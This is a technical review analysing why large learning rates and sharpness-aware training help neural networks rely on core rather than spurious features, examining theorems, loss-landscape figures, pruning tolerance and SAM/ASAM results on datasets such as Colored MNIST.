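Here $t$ is the number of steps, $n_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples in this class and the other class that have the spurious feature. Suppose there are two equally large classes and colour matches the class in 97.5% of images. The difference $n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}$ is then 95% of $n_c$, so colour contributes more than shape if its squared length is more than about 5% greater than that of shape. If colour matches the class in only 90% of images, its squared length has to be more than 25% greater.

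Both expressions contain $\eta t$, so a larger learning rate speeds up the learning of both features by the same factor. Barsbey and colleagues cite this theorem to support the claim that spurious features are learned first at any learning rate.

A second theorem applies once the linear approximation has converged. It compares the features' noise-to-signal ratios, or how much each feature varies relative to its size. If the labels are 1 and −1, the spurious feature's ratio is a tenth of the core feature's, and exceptions are rare, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14 to the output on a majority example. In an experiment with a version of Colored MNIST with a 99.5% match, colour alone almost completely determined a small convolutional network's output up to the second pass through the data.

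In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove a similar result for the cross-entropy losses of networks in a nearly linear regime. If the spurious feature is strong enough, the expected loss early in training is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on bias-aligned examples and above it on bias-conflicting ones. A network that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of $\log 2$, so the trained network initially does worse than this, on average, on bias-conflicting examples. In a ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds, the logits for the background alone also settled much faster than those for the bird alone.

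What happens next is less clear. Yang and colleagues argue that the network keeps the spurious feature, which has already brought the loss on most examples close to zero, and later overfits the exceptions. But training on the exceptions also pushes the network to rely less on the spurious feature, and it matters whether this happens before the network has memorised them.

### When exceptions are enough

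*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies this competition in a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs are strings of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither is informative alone. The third number is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

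In the first phase of training, the weights for both features grow geometrically, but the spurious feature starts ahead by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. In the second phase, the spurious feature's growth slows because the network already classifies most examples confidently, while the core feature hardly grows. If exceptions are rare enough ($\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$), accuracy approaches 100% on bias-aligned examples and 0% on bias-conflicting ones as $d$ grows. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the spurious one.

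The result changes if $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows. In the second phase, the spurious weight $w_s$ follows roughly

$$w_{s,t+1} - w_{s,t} \propto \eta\, w_{s,t}\,(1 - \lambda - p_t)$$

where $p_t$ is the network's confidence in the label that the spurious feature suggests. If the feature is right 97.5% of the time, its weight grows while the confidence is below 97.5% and shrinks once the confidence is higher. The balance is at a margin (the difference between the two logits) of

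$$\gamma^* = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

For one exception in 40, this is $\log 39 \approx 3.66$.

In an idealised version with a single neuron, the core feature then grows geometrically and eventually overtakes the spurious one. Its growth rate is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, which is about 0.40 if 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.18 if 2.5% are. In simulations of whole networks, the core feature could also overtake the spurious one when exceptions were common enough.

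The single-neuron result is derived in the limit where the step size goes to zero. Exceptions can therefore push a network towards the core feature without large steps, so this push alone does not explain what large steps add. Large steps may make the push strong before the network memorises the exceptions. Memorising is impossible in LaBonte and Muthukumar's setting because training draws new examples at every step, but a network trained on Colored MNIST sees the same 1,500 exceptions in every pass and could memorise them.

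### Confident errors on the exceptions

Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism for this effect. Early in training, the network classifies by the spurious feature and misclassifies the examples where that feature points to the wrong class. Large steps make its weights and logits grow quickly, so these errors become confident. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily, while the loss on correctly classified examples shrinks towards zero. The misclassified examples therefore dominate the batch loss, as if they had been given more weight in the training set.

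Their Proposition 1 describes the effect of the logits' scale for two classes. Suppose the network always predicts the label that the spurious feature suggests. On bias-aligned examples, the correct logit is higher by $\alpha$, and on bias-conflicting examples the wrong logit is higher by $\beta$. Multiplying all the logits by $k$ gives the losses

$$\ell_{\text{conflicting}} = \log(1 + e^{k\beta}) \approx k\beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{aligned}} = \log(1 + e^{-k\alpha}) \approx e^{-k\alpha}$$

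where the approximations hold for large $k$. The ratio of the total loss on bias-conflicting examples to the total loss on bias-aligned ones is then

$$\frac{\sum \ell_{\text{conflicting}}}{\sum \ell_{\text{aligned}}} = \mathcal{O}\big(k\,e^{\alpha k}\big)$$

The loss on the exceptions grows only in proportion to $k$. Most of the change in the ratio comes from the exponential fall in the loss on all the other examples.

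Take a batch with one bias-conflicting example and 39 bias-aligned ones, and let both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be 2.

| Scale $k$ | Loss on the conflicting example | Loss on each aligned example | Conflicting share of the batch loss | Conflicting share of the pull on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.13 | 0.127 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 4.02 | 0.018 | 85% | 58% |
| 3 | 6.00 | 0.0025 | 98% | 91% |

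Tripling the logits raises the exception's share of the loss from 30% to 98%. The last column is more relevant to the direction of the update, because an update follows the gradient, not the loss. Each example pulls on the margin with a strength equal to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At $k = 1$, this probability is 0.88 for the exception and 0.12 for each of the others, which together pull in the opposite direction with a strength of 4.65. The update therefore still increases the reliance on colour, even though the exception accounts for 30% of the loss. An update reduces this reliance only when the exception's share of the pull exceeds half, which happens at a margin above 3.66. This is the same balance point as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model.

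In the proposition, $k$ is a free quantity, and Barsbey and colleagues rely on earlier research to link the growth of the logits to the learning rate. The balance point suggests one possible explanation for this link. If training could adjust only the network's confidence in colour, very small steps would raise the margin to 3.66 and no further. The margin would reach 6 only if a step overshot the balance point, so large steps could create the situation in the last row of the table. In a real network, the other weights change at the same time, so the size of the overshoot does not follow from this simple argument.

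The main evidence for the mechanism comes from measurements during training. For each ResNet18, Barsbey and colleagues recorded the highest share of any batch's loss that came from bias-conflicting examples. They report that this peak correlates very strongly with unbiased test accuracy across datasets, and they found a similar pattern in ResNet50 networks on Colored MNIST. The attribution maps also fit the mechanism, since on both Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 focused on spurious features at first and gradually moved away from them as bias-conflicting examples came to dominate the loss.

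But the learning rate may affect the peak and the accuracy separately. A better test would cap the loss on bias-conflicting examples while keeping the learning rate high. If the cap removed most of the gain in accuracy, confident errors would probably be the cause of that gain.

Some evidence suggests that giving extra weight to the exceptions can be enough to weaken reliance on spurious features. Focal loss at its best setting achieved about the same accuracy on Colored MNIST as the best learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues also compare their mechanism to Nam and colleagues' debiasing method, which deliberately gives less weight to examples that a network learns early. This evidence does not show that large learning rates work through reweighting.

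### Resetting spurious neurons

In a second proposition, Barsbey and colleagues examine which weights change, since pressure against the spurious feature does not explain this by itself. They treat the network's output as the sum of a core part, a spurious part and a remainder. As the logits grow, the total gradient on the spurious part becomes exponentially larger than the gradient on the core part.

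This result depends largely on the assumption that the core part has already settled. In the proof, bias-conflicting examples then have no effect on the core part in the limit, so their growing gradient can only change the spurious part. The proposition describes how a network might discard a spurious feature once it has a stable core feature, but not how it learns the core feature.

Barsbey and colleagues based the assumption on two ResNet18 networks trained on Colored MNIST, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.001. They called a neuron class-dominant if its CSI was higher than its BSI, and bias-dominant otherwise. At the higher rate, the great majority of neurons that were class-dominant after about ten steps, and often all of them, stayed so until the end of training. Many of the neurons that were bias-dominant at that point became class-dominant. If the final classifications had been random,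 fewer of the early class-dominant neurons would have stayed class-dominant, since the final share of class-dominant neurons was 55.4% in one network and 85.9% in the other.

Barsbey and colleagues also followed individual neurons in a fully connected network trained with a learning rate of 0.1. A neuron's use of colour built up over several steps, then fell abruptly after an unusually large gradient update. They call this a reset and compare it to the catapult effect. They presume that errors on bias-conflicting examples caused these updates, but leave a closer examination to future work.

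The spurious feature may remain elsewhere in the network after such resets, even if the network uses it much less. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, the neurons split into two groups, one for each feature, and the group for the spurious feature remained even when exceptions were common. Qiu and colleagues likewise found the spurious feature in the representations of networks that had learned the core feature well.

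### Oscillation and weak features

*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argues that oscillation of the network's output during training causes the network to learn features it would not learn with small steps. Unlike the previous explanation, this one doesn't depend on errors on exceptions.

Lu and colleagues use inputs with three patches. One patch always contains a weak feature $yv$, where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1. Another contains a strong feature $yu$ in most examples and noise in the remaining small fraction $\rho$. The last patch is always noise. They compare the weak feature to the shape of an object and the strong one to its background. A two-layer convolutional network with $m$ filters per class learns to predict the label by minimizing squared error.

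The mechanism is easiest to see with a single training example that has both features. Let $F_t$ be the network's output multiplied by the label, so that training aims for $F_t = 1$. Consider a filter that supports the correct label, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be its responses to the strong and weak features. As long as both are positive, the update rule gives

$$a_{t+1} = a_t\,\big[1 + A(1 - F_t)\big], \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t\,\big[1 + rA(1 - F_t)\big]$$

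where $A = 2\eta\|u\|^2/m$ and $r = \|v\|^2/\|u\|^2$. Both responses depend on the same error, but the response to the weak feature changes much less at each step. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, for example, $r$ was 0.04.

With small steps, $F_t$ rises smoothly to 1 and learning stops. If the strong response grows a hundredfold on the way, the weak one grows by a factor of only about $100^{0.04}$, or 1.2, so the strong feature fits the label before the weak one develops.

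With large steps, $F_t$ swings around 1 without settling. One might expect the positive and negative errors to cancel out, but they don't. The strong response has to stay within bounds, so a rise by a factor of 1.5 must be followed by a fall to two thirds. The first factor requires an error $1 - F_t$ of $0.5/A$, while the second requires an error of only $-0.33/A$. The errors therefore add up to a positive number in every cycle:

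| | Output $F_t$ | Change in strong response | Change in weak response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.57 | +50% | +2.0% |
| Second step | 1.29 | −33% | −1.3% |
| Both steps together | | 0 | +0.64% |

The table uses $r = 0.04$ and $A = 1.17$, close to the value of 1.2 in the experiment. The weak response grows by 0.64% every two steps, which multiplies it by about 24 over 1,000 steps. The growth slows once the weak feature contributes a substantial part of the output.

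The theorem for many training examples requires the output to miss its target by at least $\delta$ at every step on examples with the strong feature, where $\delta$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. Under this and several other conditions, the weak feature's contribution to the output reaches at least $\delta/4$ at some point for at least one class. If the learning rate is below $m/(6\|u\|^2)$, the network's response to the weak feature stays near its starting size. On a test example without the strong feature, a network that meets the theorem's conditions is then almost certainly right, at least for the class the theorem covers, while a network trained at the lower rate does about as well as chance.

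Lu and colleagues assume the oscillation instead of deriving it from the learning rate. Their experiment showed the predicted contrast between learning rates of 1.2 and 0.1, but it did not satisfy all the conditions of the theorem. For that network, the theorem requires the large learning rate to be between 0.5 and 0.8 and the weak feature to be at most 1% as long as the strong one, but in the experiment it was 20% as long. The experiment therefore supports the general mechanism more than the exact theorem.

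In this model, the strong feature is also absent from some examples but never indicates the wrong label. To classify a Colored MNIST image with a misleading colour correctly, the network needs shape to outweigh colour, and the guaranteed contribution of $\delta/4$ is less than 0.2. Oscillation could help a network learn the core feature, but this theorem does not show that oscillation reduces the use of the spurious one.

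### The order of learning and spikes in the loss

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, attributed the benefit of starting at a large learning rate to the order in which networks learn different patterns. Barsbey and colleagues count this work among the earliest evidence that large and small learning rates lead networks to learn qualitatively different features, but note that it does not address shifts between training and test data.

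This explanation is hard to apply directly to spurious features. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, the learning rate cancels out of the comparison between the two features, so it does not change which one the network learns first. The order could still matter later, if large steps delay memorising exceptions and leave more time for learning the core feature.

*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) links spikes in the training loss to generalisation through feature learning. Barsbey and colleagues' resets also involve sudden large updates, after which the network relies on different features. If the two phenomena are the same, spikes in the loss should coincide with confident errors on bias-conflicting examples and with a fall in the use of colour. Recording all three at each step would test this.

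### Margins

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* that networks rely on spurious features because training approaches a max-margin solution. This solution makes the smallest margin on any training example as large as possible for weights of a given size. A strong spurious feature helps because it produces large margins on most examples with small weights. The network can then use its remaining capacity to memorise the exceptions.

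According to Barsbey and colleagues, Puli and colleagues suggest that networks trained with large learning rates may be unable to get close to the max-margin solution and might instead have margins that are more uniform across examples. As evidence, Puli and colleagues reported that the average losses on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples were closer together at large learning rates.

Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets. On Colored MNIST, the average loss on bias-conflicting examples was about 260 times the loss on bias-aligned ones at a small learning rate, and about 290 times at a large one. On Double MNIST, the ratio rose from about 105 at a small learning rate to about 135,000 at a large one. They conclude that the earlier evidence does not generalise across data distributions.

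The Colored MNIST figures are so close that they give little support to either side, and losses are a poor measure of margins. If a network's margins are 4 on bias-aligned examples and 2 on bias-conflicting ones, the losses are 0.018 and 0.127, which differ by a factor of 7. Tripling all the logits changes none of the network's predictions and still leaves one margin twice the other, but the losses then differ by a factor of about 400. Since large learning rates tend to produce larger logits, the loss ratio can increase even if the relative margins stay the same. This weakens Barsbey and colleagues' objection, but it also means that similar losses are not good evidence for uniform margins. Dividing the margins by the overall scale of the logits would allow a fairer comparison.

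### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What the training data must contain | Loss in the theory | What large steps do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | bias-conflicting examples | cross-entropy | make the logits grow quickly |
| Oscillation | a strong and a weak feature, which may always agree | squared error | keep the output swinging around the label |
| Margins | exceptions that the network can memorise | losses that reward large margins | keep the network from reaching the max-margin solution |

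These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different results if colour matches the digit in every training image. There would be no exceptions to reweight, so the learning rate should have little effect through confident errors. The oscillation mechanism could still operate, because it works even for a single example in which the two features agree. If it does, networks trained with large steps should do better on images without colour than those trained with small steps.

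Training with squared error would provide another test, because squared error penalises outputs that go beyond the label, so larger steps could not make the network ever more confident in the same way. With one exception in 40, the best output based on colour alone is 0.95, and the exception then accounts for 97.5% of the loss at any learning rate. If confident errors are the main explanation, the learning rate should matter less with squared error than with cross-entropy. Under the oscillation theory, it should still matter.

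Longer training should bring a network closer to the max-margin solution, so if the margin explanation is right, the advantage of large steps should eventually fade. Accuracy stayed stable in Barsbey and colleagues' longer runs, which is evidence against the margin explanation unless networks approach the max-margin solution too slowly for the effect to appear in that time.

Neither of the other explanations accounts for Mirzaie and colleagues' finding that full-batch gradient descent lacks the benefit. Proposition 1 holds for a batch of any size, including the entire training set, and the oscillation argument for a single example involves no randomness. The varying mix of examples in small batches may matter. At a batch size of 100 on Colored MNIST, about 8% of batches contain no exception and about 4% contain six or more. Batches with no exception push the network towards colour unopposed,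 while those with six or more push it away unusually strongly. Barsbey and colleagues' proposition does not include this variation.

Oscillation may also be connected to the width of minima, although Lu and colleagues' argument does not use width. In full-batch training, oscillation holds the sharpness near the stability limit. The same oscillation could therefore both strengthen a weak core feature and keep the network out of sharp regions, without either effect causing the other.

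## The evidence that links wide minima to core features

None of the proposed explanations for the learning rate's effect on core feature use requires a wide minimum. The evidence linking wide minima to core feature use comes mainly from one figure and one sentence in Barsbey and colleagues' paper.

### How to draw a loss landscape

A network with ten million weights is a point in a space of ten million dimensions, so nobody can plot its loss in every direction. But three points that don't lie on one line determine a plane, and a researcher with three trained networks can plot the loss on the plane that contains them. If their weights are $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, every point on the plane has the form

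$$w(s,t) = w_A + s\,(w_B - w_A) + t\,(w_C - w_A)$$

The three networks are at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At $(0.5, 0)$, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. The researcher picks a grid of values for $s$ and $t$, builds the network at each grid point, computes its training loss and draws contour lines of equal loss. Only the three original networks come from training. If the networks use batch normalisation, the researcher also has to recompute the averages in those layers at every grid point.

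To keep distances accurate, the triangle formed by the three networks should be plotted in its true proportions. Suppose A is 10 units from both B and C, which are 12 units from each other. With A at the origin and B at (10, 0), C belongs at (2.8, 9.6). A contour that encloses a large area around a network then means that the network's weights can move far within this plane before the loss reaches the contour's value. The same grid works for other quantities, such as test accuracy.

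### One figure and one sentence

The three panels of Barsbey and colleagues' figure show training loss on a logarithmic scale, accuracy on unbiased test data, and BSI, which measures how selectively neurons respond to the spurious feature. The panels cover the same region and mark three networks. Two differ in learning rate (0.001 and 0.01), and the third was trained with focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight. The labelled contours run from −7.5 to 0 for the loss, from 20% to 80% for accuracy and from 0.27 to 0.36 for BSI.

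Neither the caption nor the text gives the dataset, the architecture or the method used to construct the plane, but the contour values narrow down the dataset. No network in the paper's tables exceeded 52% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 or MNIST-CIFAR, so an 80% contour rules these out. An accuracy of 20% would be strange on a task with two classes, where guessing gives 50%. That leaves Colored MNIST and Double MNIST.

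The main text has one sentence about the figure, which describes it as a demonstration that "different methods create robustness through different dynamics" and refers readers to the supplement for more. The supplement does not discuss the figure, but it does contain the sentence about "initial evidence" that the wide minima found by large learning rates are associated with greater core feature use. That sentence cites no figure. It presumably refers to this one, because no other figure in the paper maps the loss around trained networks.

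On this reading, the network trained at 0.01 should lie in a wider low-loss region than the one trained at 0.001, and BSI should be lower around it. The paper reports neither region's width, nor the BSI for any of the three networks, so readers can check the claim only by comparing contours by eye.

The focal loss network could be evidence against a general link between wide minima and core features. In the paper's other experiments, focal loss raised unbiased accuracy about as much as a large learning rate did on Colored MNIST, and the phrase "different dynamics" suggests that the two methods look different in the figure. If the focal loss network has high accuracy and a narrow low-loss region, a network can use core features without being in a wide minimum.

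### What one plane can show

The figure covers only a small part of the effect it is supposed to explain. Its larger learning rate is 0.01, whereas Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Colored MNIST at rates up to 0.25 and usually chose 0.1 as their example of a high rate. For full-batch gradient descent, the stability limit would be 2,000 at the figure's smaller rate and 200 at its larger one. Without Hessian eigenvalues, we cannot tell whether either network came near its limit, or whether the step size affected the width of its minimum.

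Testing more learning rates would also allow an argument that Barsbey and colleagues make about sparsity. They find that as the learning rate increases, unbiased accuracy starts to improve before the activations become sparser, and conclude that sparse representations are a side effect of large learning rates and not the reason for better accuracy. Similarly, if accuracy improved at learning rates that left the minimum as narrow as before, width could not be the reason for that improvement.

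Another limitation is that a plane can miss the directions in which a minimum is sharp. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the curvature is

$$u^{\top} H\,u = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(u\cdot v_i)^2$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian. Each eigenvalue counts only to the extent that $u$ points along its eigenvector. Suppose one network has a sharpness of 200, but only 3% of the squared length of $u$ lies along the sharp direction and the loss is flat in the others. The plot then shows a curvature of 6. A second network with a sharpness of 20 shows a curvature of 10 if half of the squared length lies along its sharp direction. The first network looks wider, although it is ten times as sharp.

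In a network with ten million weights, a random $u$ would have, on average, only one ten-millionth of its squared length along any given eigenvector. The directions in the figure connect trained networks, so they are not random, but there is no reason to expect them to align with the sharpest directions.

The scale of the weights can distort the comparison too. Barsbey and colleagues note that weights grow quickly at large learning rates. Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer doubles the width of the low-loss region without changing the network's outputs. The minimum reached with a learning rate of 0.01 could therefore look wider just because the weights are larger.

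The BSI panel needs similar caution. Far from the trained networks, the training loss is high and the mixtures of weights may classify poorly. These networks can have a low BSI because their neurons respond to nothing in particular, so only the BSI inside the low-loss regions is informative. The labelled contours differ by just 0.09 over the whole panel, and it is hard to judge whether that is large because the paper's tables list CSI but not BSI.

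### Confidence flattens the loss

Cross-entropy is never negative, so the contour labels in the first panel must be logarithms of the loss. If they are natural logarithms, the loss ranges from about 0.0006 to 1, and each step of 1.5 between contours multiplies the loss by about 4.5.

On this scale, the size of the innermost contours depends heavily on how low the loss is at the minimum. The table shows three parabolas, each with a curvature of 1.

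| Loss at the minimum | Distance to the −7.5 contour | Distance to the −3 contour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.315 |
| 0.0005 | 0.010 | 0.314 |
| 0.001 | no such contour | 0.312 |

All three minima are equally wide, but at the −7.5 contour the first appears three times as wide as the second, and the third doesn't appear at all. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, a lower loss mostly means it is more confident.

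Confidence also reduces the curvature itself. For two classes, let $m$ be the margin, the correct logit minus the wrong one, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ be the probability of the correct label. The loss on the example is $\ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$, and its first two derivatives are

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{dm^2} = p(1-p)$$

The margin depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives this example's contribution to the Hessian:

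$$\nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top} - (1-p)\,\nabla^2 m$$

The first term depends on how sensitive the margin is to the weights, and the second on how that sensitivity changes. Both have a factor that shrinks quickly as the margin grows.

| Margin $m$ | Loss | $1-p$ | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.0181 | 0.0180 | 0.0177 |
| 6 | 0.00248 | 0.00247 | 0.00247 |

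At large margins, all three columns are close to $e^{-m}$, so the logarithm of the loss is close to $-m$. The low-loss region of a log-loss plot is therefore nearly a map of the network's confidence. If all training examples had the same margin, the −6 contour would lie where that margin was about 6.

The factor $p(1-p)$ falls about 43-fold as the margin grows from 2 to 6, but the curvature doesn't always fall by that much, because larger logits can also be more sensitive to the weights. Suppose the margin triples because all the weights in the last layer triple. The margin's sensitivity to those weights stays the same, so the first term falls 43-fold for the last layer. A change in an earlier layer now moves the margin three times as far, which makes $\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top}$ nine times larger, so the first term falls only about fivefold for earlier layers. If the last layer were scaled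 up further, to a margin of 10, the term for earlier layers would be more than 90 times smaller than at a margin of 2. Below a margin of about 2.4, scaling up the last layer increases the term for earlier layers.

Large learning rates could therefore produce both wide minima and core feature use by making the logits grow quickly. Early in training, large logits lead to confident errors on bias-conflicting examples, which Barsbey and colleagues believe push the network towards core features. At the end of training, large logits lead to confident correct answers, which flatten the loss. Wide minima and core feature use would then occur together even if neither affected the other.

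Confidence could also be part of a more direct link between core features and wide minima. Suppose a network has a margin of 6 on the 97.5% of training images with the usual colour, but only 2 on the exceptions, which it has memorised. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then about 0.0050, and the exceptions account for just over half of it. A network that recognises the shapes might have a margin of 6 on the exceptions too. That would halve the average, so learning the core feature would flatten the minimum by making the exceptions easy to classify.

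One could separate this effect from a general increase in the logits by dividing each network's logits by a constant, chosen to give all networks the same training loss, and redrawing the landscape. The division would not change any predictions. If the minimum found at the larger learning rate still looked wider, the network's overall confidence could not be the whole explanation. Comparing networks trained to the same very low loss would serve a similar purpose. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST until the loss fell below 0.00001. They report these networks' accuracy and properties of their representations, but not the width of their minima.

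The same correction matters for the focal loss network. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by $(1-p)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 2$ and a margin of 2, this factor is 0.014, so increasing the margin further reduces the loss very little. A network trained this way may therefore end with smaller margins, which make its cross-entropy loss higher and more strongly curved, even if it relies on shape. A narrow region around it would then be weak evidence about its features.

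### Tolerance to pruning as a rough substitute

The paper has no numerical measure of width, but its pruning experiments provide something similar. Pruning a neuron sets its weights to zero, which moves them in particular directions and much further than the small displacements that define sharpness. The experiments have an advantage over the landscape figure because they use accuracy instead of loss, so scaling up the logits cannot make a network look more tolerant of pruning.

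The table shows the highest accuracy and the highest average share of accuracy retained after pruning that ResNet18 reached on Double MNIST as the researchers varied each setting.

| Setting varied | Highest unbiased accuracy (%) | Highest share retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 96.4 | 80 |
| Momentum | 95.7 | 76 |
| Focal loss | 95.9 | 66 |
| Batch size | 96.6 | 51 |

The two values in a row may come from different networks, but no network in the batch-size series retained more than 51%. The one that scored 96.6% therefore tolerated pruning less well than the most tolerant networks in the learning-rate series. Networks can evidently reach the same unbiased accuracy with very different tolerance to changes in their weights.

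The reverse also occurs between architectures. On Colored MNIST, fully connected networks retained at least 93% of their accuracy after pruning at every learning rate, but their accuracy never exceeded 76.1%. ResNet50 retained at most 49% but reached 86.4% accuracy. If tolerance to pruning is even a rough guide to width, these results suggest that a wide minimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for core feature use. They are weaker evidence about networks that differ only in learning rate, where accuracy and tolerance generally rise together.

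### Different features and different basins

Another way to relate the loss landscape to features is to ask whether networks that use different features lie in different basins, or low-loss regions. The usual test follows the straight line between two networks. The barrier between A and B is

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)w_A + t\,w_B\big) - (1-t)L(w_A) - t\,L(w_B)\Big]$$

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss barrier along the straight line between them is close to zero. In a plot of three networks, these lines are the sides of the triangle. Mode connectivity is the more general idea that a path of low loss, which may be curved, joins two trained networks.

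*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) claims in its title that linear connections between networks give information about how they generalise. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) relates mode connectivity to the similarity of the mechanisms behind networks' predictions, and uses this relationship to study fine-tuning. Both papers concern whether networks are connected, which is different from how wide their minima are.

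If networks that rely on colour and networks that rely on shape do lie in separate basins, a large learning rate might help by moving the weights into the shape basin early in training. The network could then keep using shape after the learning rate fell, even if the shape basin were no wider than the colour basin. This would fit Barsbey and colleagues' finding that about 1,000 steps at a high rate gave almost the full benefit. Sadrtdinov and colleagues' best networks also reached about the same accuracy whichever small learning rate followed the initial large one, as one might expect if the large rate had already determined the basin.

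A barrier is weak evidence about width because it is measured between two networks, and each network's minimum has its own width. Take a single weight with one minimum at −1 and another at 1, and let the loss at each point be the lower of two parabolas centred on these minima. If the curvatures are 1 and 20, so that one minimum is 20 times as sharp as the other, the barrier is about 1.34. It is also about 1.34 if both curvatures are 2.67.

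Barriers can even separate networks that compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU neurons that returns its input unchanged:

$$f(x) = \text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(-x) = x$$

The first neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the two neurons leaves the function unchanged. But halfway between the original network and the swapped one, every weight is zero, so the output is zero for every input. The loss is therefore high there, although the networks at both ends use the same features.

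Large networks have far more ways to reorder their neurons, so the separate low-loss regions in Barsbey and colleagues' figure could come from a different order of neurons instead of different features. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the neurons of two networks before comparing them, but even a barrier that remained after matching would not show that the network using core features had the wider minimum.

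### Sharpness measured against spurious reliance

Andriushchenko and colleagues' 50 BERT networks are a more direct test than the landscape figure. All 50 used the same learning rate, and the flatter ones tended to make more errors on the misleading HANS pairs.

The flatter of two networks had the higher error in about 62% of pairs when flatness was measured by worst-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalisation. With logit normalisation, the share fell to about 55%. Chance alone would often produce that share among 50 networks, so it is compatible with no relationship between flatness and error. Differences in the networks' confidence may explain much of the 62% result.

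But the correlation was negative for every version of the measure, with or without logit normalisation, so confidence is unlikely to explain the whole trend. The pretrained language model may already have contained both the reliable and the misleading features, so a network that learns digits from scratch could behave differently.

Mirzaie and colleagues report a contrast between SGD and full-batch gradient descent that would allow a similar test with image networks. If full-batch networks reached minima as wide as those of SGD networks with the same training loss, but still relied more on spurious features, the width of the minima would not be enough to explain the difference.

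## What happens when training seeks flatness directly

If wide minima cause networks to use core features, a training method that seeks wide minima should increase core feature use even at a small learning rate. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is the best-known such method. It often helps, but it also changes how a network learns features, so better results with SAM are not necessarily evidence that width matters.

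### The two steps of SAM

SAM, which Foret and co-workers introduced in 2020, makes every update in two steps. It first moves the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\tilde w = w + \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\|\nabla L(w)\|}$$

It then computes the gradient at this worse point, but applies it to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde w_t)$$

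In practice both gradients come from the same small batch, and because there are two to compute, an update takes about twice as much computation as in SGD. The aim is to lower the highest loss at any nearby point, which is lower around a wide minimum than around an equally deep sharp one.

SAM also lowers the stability limit on sharpness. Take full-batch training on a quadratic loss, and let $x$ be the distance from the minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$. The gradient at $\tilde w$ has the component $\lambda x + \rho\lambda^2 x/\|\nabla L\|$ in this direction, so $x$ shrinks only if

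$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{\rho\lambda}{\|\nabla L\|}\right) < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

With $\rho = 0$ this is the usual limit, 2,000 for a learning rate of 0.001. With $\rho = 0.045$ and a gradient of length 1, it falls to 200, the same limit as for plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. SAM can therefore rule out sharp minima without large steps. The limit changes during training because it depends on the length of the gradient.

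Adaptive SAM (ASAM), by Kwon and co-workers, measures the first step relative to the size of each weight, as adaptive sharpness does:

$$\tilde w_j = w_j + \rho\,\frac{w_j^2\,g_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2 g_k^2}}$$

where $g_j$ is the slope of the loss for weight $j$. The network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v\cdot\text{relu}(ux)$, shows the difference. Suppose its output is slightly too high, so that raising it further increases the loss, and let $\rho$ be 0.05.

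| | $u = 1$, $v = 1$ | $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output after SAM's first step | +7% | +50% |
| Change in output after ASAM's first step | +7% | +7% |

Only ASAM treats these two equivalent networks alike. ASAM's $\rho$ is not comparable with SAM's. An ASAM step with $\rho = 10$, spread evenly over the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet18, would change each weight by only about 0.3%.

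### ASAM compared with a large learning rate

Barsbey and colleagues included ASAM in their comparison of training settings, with $\rho$ between 0.01 and 10. The table gives the highest values that ResNet18 reached as they varied each setting. The highest accuracy and the highest CSI may come from different networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%), learning rate | Accuracy (%), ASAM | Accuracy (%), L2 | CSI, learning rate | CSI, ASAM | CSI, L2 |
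|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 92.2 | 91.0 | 89.7 | 0.644 | 0.508 | 0.873 |
| Double MNIST | 96.4 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 0.631 | 0.488 | 0.896 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 47.5 | 34.1 | 47.1 | 0.376 | 0.261 | 0.533 |

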